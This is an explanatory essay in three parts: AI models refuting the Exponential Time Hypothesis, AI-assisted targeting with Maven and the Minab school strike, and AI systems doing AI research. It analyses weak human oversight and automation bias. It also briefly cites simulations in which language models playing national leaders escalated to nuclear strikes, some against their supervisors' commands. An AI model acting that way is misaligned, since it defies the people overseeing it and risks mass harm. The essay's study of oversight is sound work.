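The real algorithms need even larger puzzles to save any time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm, in the form that reaches the proved running time, tries every possible solution on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). This is because the method works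 in levels, each of which lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes in the structure the algorithm works on. If one level needs a structure of a million nodes, the next needs a trillion, and the one after that a trillion trillion.

The result is no use to an engineer who runs 3-SAT programs to check a chip design. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs used in practice.

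The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. The hypothesis implies that P and NP are different, but refuting it doesn't show that they are the same. An algorithm can be faster than 2^(cn) and still be much slower than polynomial time. For 10,000 variables, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2^100 of them, while one that took n^3 would need a trillion.

The result also does not speed up every problem in NP, because rewriting a problem as 3-SAT can add too many variables. Fortnow's examples are the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) and Subset Sum (deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems in which the chosen points of a network must be connected. A natural way to encode that condition for n points uses about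 n log n variables. The proved exponent then becomes roughly n × √(log n) × log log n, which is larger than n and so worse than trying every set of points.

### How the proofs came out

Going by the published dates, Anthropic had its result first. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input." Tokens are words or pieces of words, so the model wrote about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

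OpenAI published first, on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation together with results in mathematics and physics. The company described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to be turned into scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results, and it took their advice on how to release them. For this result the experts were Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams. They explained their role to other theoretical computer scientists in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* and asked them to join in.

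Anthropic released its paper within a day. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gives a slower algorithm. Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" and advised readers of Computational Complexity to start with O'Donnell's version.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, so a person has to compare the two. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and found it correct.

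Anthropic had AI make the comparison. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper, which describes the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models." Copies of one model may share a blind spot, so ten of them are a much weaker check than ten independent readers. That weakness matters little here because OpenAI's model reached the same conclusion, as did the simpler proofs.

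### Who held the six roles

| Role | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Proposing | The companies' models, which found the algorithms |
| Setting the goal | Impagliazzo and Paturi, who posed the question; probably company staff, who aimed models at open problems |
| Authorising | The companies, which supplied the computing power and chose when to publish |
| Carrying out | The models, with staff helping on presentation at Anthropic |
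| Checking | Lean, copies of Claude, and outside researchers |
| Stopping or reversing | Each company for its own work until it published, and nobody afterwards |

The models did more here than Evo did when it proposed virus genomes, since they also carried out most of the work and some of the checking. Anthropic does not say in its account who gave Claude the problem, but OpenAI's practice earlier that month suggests how such problems are chosen. On 6 October the company released more than 700 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems given to it, so it must have been given more than 3,700. Whoever draws up a list that long is choosing a field for the AI to search, with little idea which problems it will solve.

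Nobody could steer the answer, because the hypothesis was already false when Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it. People could affect only whether and when anyone found out, and what they did next. By the counterfactual test, each company had little influence even over the timing. If OpenAI's managers had left the hypothesis alone or kept their refutation secret, it would have made little difference, because Anthropic already had a refutation. Soon afterwards OpenAI had one too, so the same was true of Anthropic.

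There is also no sign that the models steered the outcome. Two different models reached the same result, and both algorithms count a puzzle's solutions, which is more than the refutation required. If a model's own aims had shaped the outcome, the two results would probably differ more.

### Two discoveries in one month

Sociologists have long used such coincidences to argue that discoveries would be made regardless of who worked on them. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that discoveries depend mostly on existing knowledge, because if they depended on one person's genius, two people would rarely make the same discovery at about the same time. On this view,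 calculus would have come only a little later without Newton.

The list contains only the coincidences, so it can't show how common they are among all discoveries. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, argued that they are more common than they appear. A scientist who learns that a rival has published usually drops the project, and historians then record one discoverer where there would have been two.

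The events of October 2026 partly fit this argument. Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything, so it can't have copied a published proof. The matching publication dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic held its result for ten days, then released it after OpenAI's and mentioned OpenAI's work. Anthropic probably hurried the release to share the credit.

The two refutations may instead have coincided because the companies build similar systems, train them on much the same published mathematics and aim them at the same famous problems. If so, the refutations were less independent than Newton's and Leibniz's development of calculus. They would show what these companies' models could do in late 2026, but not that others working on the hypothesis would also have refuted it.

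Earlier events in 2026 show that AI companies' targets overlap closely. OpenAI's AI disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's staff then gave the same problem to their own model, which also solved it, often by a different method (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*).

Companies can also learn which problems to work on from other people's unfinished research. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague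 were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. Nobody appears to have made a similar allegation about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent.

The two explanations are compatible. Human researchers had nearly all the same literature and did not find the algorithm in 27 years, though O'Donnell could write a simpler version within two days of seeing it. They lacked a model able to search that literature for an unexpected combination. Once two companies had such models, the refutation was probably only months away, whatever either company wanted. In Dafoe's example of neural network training, the price of computing similarly determined roughly when the advance would come. But this refutation became possible when it did because a handful of companies had decided to build such models and use them on mathematics.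 They could have decided otherwise, at least for a while.

### What fell with the hypothesis

Researchers mostly used the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. They would prove that a fast algorithm for some problem would give a fast one for 3-SAT, and conclude that the problem had no fast algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of such results in the hundreds if not thousands. A stronger version, which supported many more results, is also false.

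One of these results concerns finding k people in a group of n who all know one another. Checking every set of k people takes about n^k steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do much better. That may still be true, but the proof relied on the hypothesis. Other conclusions were false. One was that there is no 2^o(n) algorithm for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest junctions to guard in a road network so that every road has a guard on at least one end. Such an algorithm is now known.

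Belief in the hypothesis had also discouraged people from looking for algorithms that exist. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether k changes to a network, each adding or removing one link, can split it into groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Others soon showed that this was impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The refutation reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presented such an algorithm in November.

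Theorists now have to choose what to assume instead. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c below 1, such as 0.99. The October algorithms are far too slow to refute it. They save a factor of roughly √(log n) in the exponent, while an exponent of n^0.99 would save a factor of n^0.01, which is far larger when n is large enough. Brunner and colleagues show that the usual method of proving problems hard still works under the older hypothesis, though the conclusions are somewhat weaker.

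It is harder to decide whether to trust the replacement, because the evidence for such assumptions has always been thin. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on a similar conjecture, about how quickly a computer can find three numbers on a list that add up to zero. He gave two reasons for believing that nobody could beat the known method by much: many people had tried, and it was his opinion. He added that the first was not mathematical evidence. The October result shows how weak that reason can be, since decades of failure by a small community may show only the limits of that community. Failed attempts by AI models will presumably become part of the evidence, and they count for more if the models are good at finding what people miss.

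The refutation gives no practical help to anyone trying to break codes. An attacker can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have thousands or perhaps millions of variables, and on puzzles of that size the new algorithms only try every possible solution. A subexponential attack also doesn't always make an encryption method unusable. One has existed for decades against RSA, a common method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and its users have responded with longer keys. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow asked on the blog Computational Complexity what people could do with P = NP that they can't already do by other means, and he still named code-breaking as the exception.

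### Finding an answer and using it

A correct proof is of limited use to researchers who don't understand it. Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had written its early October papers badly. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow replies that people's first versions are often no clearer. He recalls that in 1985, as a new graduate student, he had checked every step of a difficult proof for his supervisor, but when asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." Similarly, readers of a Lean proof know that the theorem is true, but they need something like O'Donnell's version to see why and to judge what else the method could do.

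The gap between finding a result and using it is wider in the laboratory sciences, where no program can confirm a hypothesis about a drug or a material. AI models can generate such hypotheses quickly and cheaply, but testing them takes equipment, money and months of work. Untested hypotheses will probably pile up, and scientists may have to spend more of their time checking AI output.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026) covers a survey of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT. Of these, 68 percent had used it to develop research ideas, and 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The second figure is an expectation rather than a measurement, and people who already use a product are likely to think well of it. The company also found that scientists stay involved after they hand tasks to ChatGPT, which suggests that people still do much of the checking.

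A backlog of untested hypotheses would let people choose what to test, a kind of influence they did not have over the refutation. A laboratory with a thousand untested hypotheses and money for ten experiments has to pick ten, and its choice would depend on whether its scientists cared more about malaria or baldness. If checking the hypotheses takes too long and the laboratory lets a model rank them, its scientists may lose that influence and end up testing the model's top ten regardless of their own preferences.

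## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the value of human approval

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Software helped American officers choose what to bomb, and they had little time to consider each target. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of a program called the Maven Smart System.

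The technological threshold in this case was the ability to turn large amounts of sensor data into strikes faster than any staff of human analysts could. Officially, a person still approved each target. That person could in principle stop a bad strike, but approval is a weak safeguard if proposed targets arrive quickly, nearly all look right, and the approver sees only what the software shows.

### How Maven turns data into a strike

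The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with software that recognises objects in images. Palantir, an American data company, has since developed it into a much broader system. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes its use, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data.
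2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
3. It suggests targets. Users can ask for a list by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and the software ranks the entries by importance.
4. It finds the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack.
5. An officer reviews the proposal and selects it by clicking on a screen.
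6. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces new lists, all within minutes.

The software does much of the proposing and some of the checking, two of the six roles, while the officer does a third, authorising. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares choosing a target this way to ordering a takeaway from a menu of suggestions. An officer who picks from a ranked list, like the voters who could only accept or reject a dam, may never learn which options were left out.

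More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026, a step meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the system supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

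Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude added to Maven after its integration in late 2024. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets. Klare writes that officers can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. All three could be right, since summaries of the files on two hundred sites affect which sites an officer looks at first.

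The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the software has probably improved since. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures also measure how well Maven recognises things in images, such as a vehicle under trees, whereas the worst known error of the war involved a building that had stood in the same place for years.

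### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The provincial governor said it hit at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 180.

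The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Chennamkulath (2026) describes the reported sequence of errors in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relying largely on officials who told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. For years, satellite images had shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some American analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main database used for targeting. The Decoder reports that one analyst wrote a note about the change in 2019, but it never reached that database.

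Officials initially told The New York Times in March that the strike probably resulted from human error rather than new technology. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. They said that the compound was almost certainly on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

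Later reports gave speed and software a larger role. In July, three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found not only old intelligence but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

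Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that the use of AI in the strike did not cross his company's "red lines", according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that he stressed that a human makes the final decision.

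| Claim | Basis | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A strike destroyed the school and killed well over 100 people, mostly children | Video, satellite images, casualty lists | Established, though counts of the dead differ |
| An American missile hit it | A preliminary military assessment and verified video of a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door | Very well supported; Washington has not formally accepted blame |
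| The targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Well supported but not officially published |
| Officers ignored warnings about old intelligence | Three anonymous sources | Allegation |
| Heavy reliance on AI contributed | Officials describing the unpublished inquiry | Allegation, at odds with what officials said in March |
| Claude contributed to this strike | No public evidence either way | Unknown |

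If the alerts existed, the software's users would have been warned that the record was old and gone ahead anyway. The error at Minab would then have come partly from ignoring the software rather than trusting it blindly. But a person can ignore a machine's warning and still trust its target list too much. Both save time, so officers under pressure to keep up the pace have reason to do both.

### An inquiry without a published result

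President Donald Trump at first said that Iran had hit the school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Michigan Public also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply reduced the office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

A general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took over the inquiry. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent). An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes (KEYT). On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation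 Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in the small and openly partisan outlet Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the document until after the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. A United Nations fact-finding mission had meanwhile found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

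This matters for human agency because checking is one of the six roles. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than in whether a person or a machine decides. The war went on for months, with thousands more strikes, before the public or most Maven users could learn what had gone wrong on the first morning.

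### Eighty-six seconds

If one officer had approved 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours without a break, each approval would have taken about 86 seconds. Twenty officers working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. The pace then slowed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which would have given the same twenty officers about 84 minutes per target.

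These figures do not show how long anyone looked at the school. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list and that reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so the click on the screen may have been the last and shortest step of a long process. The figures also don't count approvals, since one approval may cover ten buildings on a base. Officers may also have spent hours on targets they rejected.

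More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check something other than the old database entry. An officer who studied that entry all afternoon would still have taken the site for a Revolutionary Guard compound and had no reason to refuse approval. Checking a recent satellite image, even for five minutes, might have saved the school.

Commanders and politicians chose a fast pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but Iran kept fighting. This looks like Winner's reverse adaptation, because when a system is very good at producing targets, it is tempting to treat the number of targets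 as the goal.

By the counterfactual test, the leaders steered the campaign, because they could have had 200 carefully re-checked targets on the first day if they had wanted them. The officer who approved the strike on the school presumably did not want to kill children, but the strike went ahead anyway, so by the same test he or she probably did not steer the outcome. Truman was in a similar position in 1945 if, as Wellerstein argues, he believed that Hiroshima was a military base.

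### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, reports the experiment closest to targeting. Participants in a simulation saw a quick series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave random advice. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision most of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it.

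The participants had some reason to listen to the robot. They had only a shaky memory to go on, and if the robot had been a good observer, changing their minds would have improved their results. But they could not tell whether it was a good observer.

Professionals with AI training do better, but wrong advice still lowers their accuracy. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. Experience seems to protect people only partly. When Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists false AI ratings of breast scans, the least experienced rated about 20 percent of those scans correctly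 and the most experienced about 46 percent. With correct AI ratings, both groups were right on roughly four scans in five.

The design of a review task also affects whether people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some of them to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

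Reviewers will also probably miss a larger share of a targeting system's mistakes as the system improves and its mistakes become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in cluttered pictures, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If ten of 1,000 proposed strikes are mistakes and reviewers miss 30 percent of them, three will go through. Engineers who review AI-written code have the same problem.

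None of these studies tested trained targeting officers using Maven. Officers may be more careful than volunteers because they know that lives depend on their decisions, but they also work under fatigue and orders. People also make targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites later examples, including an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

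The evidence so far does not support Albergotti's suggestion that AI may make targeting safer overall, as he thinks self-driving cars do for the roads. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But anyone who says the software protects civilians should by now be able to name a war in which it did.

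### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Most of the policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded from the experimental evidence that they mostly can't.

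He then argued that such policies can do harm. Requiring a person to approve each decision makes a doubtful system look safe, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the decision, who had the least control over the system, while the people who bought it and the company that sold it can say that a person made the decision.

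The second part of the argument fits Minab better than the first. The Pentagon wanted Maven for its speed and would very likely have adopted it whatever the approval rules were. But Amodei's answer in June shows how formal approval can work as a defence. He did not know what Claude had contributed, but he could still point to the human who makes the final decision.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before using the algorithm. He does not want the algorithm to decide alone. His standard is demanding for a military, which keeps most of its methods secret, though a legislature could apply a version of it in closed session.

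Designers of review systems reply that oversight often fails because it is badly designed. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" on 199 participants. Some had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked them least, which suggests that a commander in a hurry would switch them off. Even if used, the designs may not be enough, since Holbrook's participants also decided first and still deferred to the AI.

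Airports use another method, in which scanners sometimes add a false image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag and then immediately tell the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure each screener's performance. A targeting system could likewise include invented proposals with a visible flaw, such as a playground at the target site, as long as a reliable block kept anyone from acting on them. If a unit's officers approved most of the false proposals, the unit would know that its review was a formality.

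Software could also help people reject targets. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would probably have flagged the school, but officers reportedly ignored alerts that might also have flagged it. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

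The best argument against Green is that weak review is still better than none. If officers catch one mistaken target in three, removing them would let those mistakes through. But a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task. Approval is therefore most useful when the officer knows something the software does not, and least useful when the officer can only reread its output.

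### What the rules require

Four sets of rules or commitments bear on human approval. They differ in whom they bind and in how much they ask.

| Rule | Applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force |
| US–China statement (November 2024) | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Human control, not further defined |
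| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk civilian AI, such as systems for hiring or policing | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Military use of Claude | No fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans |

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive permits such weapons, though most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. American officials have explained that the term "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately flexible and may refer to judgement about how and where to use a weapon rather than about each shot. The directive also has little bearing on Maven, because a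 missile that flies to coordinates an officer has chosen is not autonomous, however the officer chose them.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't define control or provide a way to verify it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* why verification would be hard. Under an earlier treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no instrument measures whether a president has thought independently about a program's output. They also cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes, in some cases against their supervisor's commands. A person might give the final order but rely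 on such a model's estimate that an attack was under way.

Article 14 is the most detailed of the four, and the only one that mentions automation bias. Providers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of that bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not cover purely military systems, so once these duties apply, a European bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will have to meet a stricter standard of oversight than a European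 army that uses it to select targets.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. It said that it did not intend to do either, but that a company should not dictate terms to the armed forces. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Gizmodo, it had never done this to an American company, and Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* notes that it had reserved the label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI and others took over some of its role.

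The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a reasonable point. Elected governments rather than companies should decide how a country fights, but the law the Pentagon offered to obey lets the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means. Neither position would have changed much at Minab. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that act without human approval, so it would not have ruled out a strike that an officer approves in a few seconds based on an old file.

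### When approval amounts to a decision

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Somebody outside the unit could check whether an officer at a targeting screen meets these four conditions.

The officer needs enough time to form a view of each target. A missile launcher about to fire leaves only minutes, but a compound that has stood for decades can wait a day. Fixed sites rarely need quick approval unless the commander wants to hit many of them at once. A commander who wants officers to judge each target therefore has to limit the number of targets to what the reviewers can handle, or find more reviewers.

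The officer also needs information that did not come through the system. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to decide, but he knew that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. Two officers who read the same database entry provide little more protection than one, so a second reviewer should start from different material, such as a new image or a local map.

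An officer has authority to refuse if a strike stops when they say no, even if they can't prove that the target is civilian. If strikes go ahead unless someone finds a fault, an officer with doubts but no proof will let them proceed. The order of July 1945 set that kind of default, and American crews bombed Nagasaki without a further decision. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* applies the idea of stopping by default to a whole campaign, and proposes that grave harm to civilians should automatically trigger a pause and an independent audit. A pause during a war could lead to soldiers' deaths, so it might cover only the type of target or the data source that had failed. After Minab, that would have meant re-checking every fixed site with an old entry while attacks on missile launchers continued.

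Refusal must also carry no penalty, and this is the hardest condition to meet in an army. An officer who rejects a valid target may have to explain the missed opportunity the same day, whereas one who approves a strike on a school may not hear about it for months. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, which contradicted the president. Its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The government did not say the estimate was the reason, but an analyst deciding six months later whether to object to a target would have known what had happened to him.

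## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Researchers at the leading AI companies now spend much of their day reviewing work that AI systems have produced, and the work they approve goes into the next version of those systems. No company had fully crossed the technological threshold of recursive self-improvement by early December 2026. AI models wrote most of these companies' code, but people still chose the important problems and decided what to release.

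### From an argument to a daily practice

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

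The argument does not establish how fast this would go, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 12 months to build one generation of models and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next ones take 9 months, then about 7, then 5, and the total, including the first 12 months, never passes four years. If each takes three times as much work, the next ones take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down even though the models keep getting better at research. Progress speeds up only if the gain in speed divided by the growth in work is above one, just as the selling in May 2010 fed on itself only when a certain ratio was above one. A shortage of chips or electricity could still stop the loop.

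Good assumed a machine that was better than people at everything, but AI began to help with its own development long before reaching that level. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had made one piece of the training software for its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. People had chosen what AlphaEvolve should speed up.

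"Recursive self-improvement" now has a strict and a loose meaning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the strict one when he wrote that each version of Claude could one day build the next "without human involvement", as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports. Other people use the term for any help AI gives in building its successors. The explainer *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the idea has divided the field between those who want drastic measures to prevent a disaster and those who think unrealistic fears will hold back the good AI can do.

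Building a model involves six stages, and AI has taken over some of them much further than others.

| Stage | Example | Who did it at Anthropic in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Deciding that the next model should make fewer false claims | People |
| Designing experiments | Picking which training methods to compare | People and Claude, and in one project Claude alone |
| Writing code | Programming the comparison | Mostly Claude |
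| Running | Starting the jobs and fixing crashes | Often Claude, for hours at a time |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a gain is real | People, with Claude as a first reviewer of code |
| Releasing | Offering the model to the public | The company's leaders |

A company could hand over most of its research work to AI systems and keep most of the control, as long as its staff chose the problems and judged the results well.

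### What Anthropic has measured

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a time horizon of about four minutes for one of its models in March 2024 and, two years later, 12 hours for another. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

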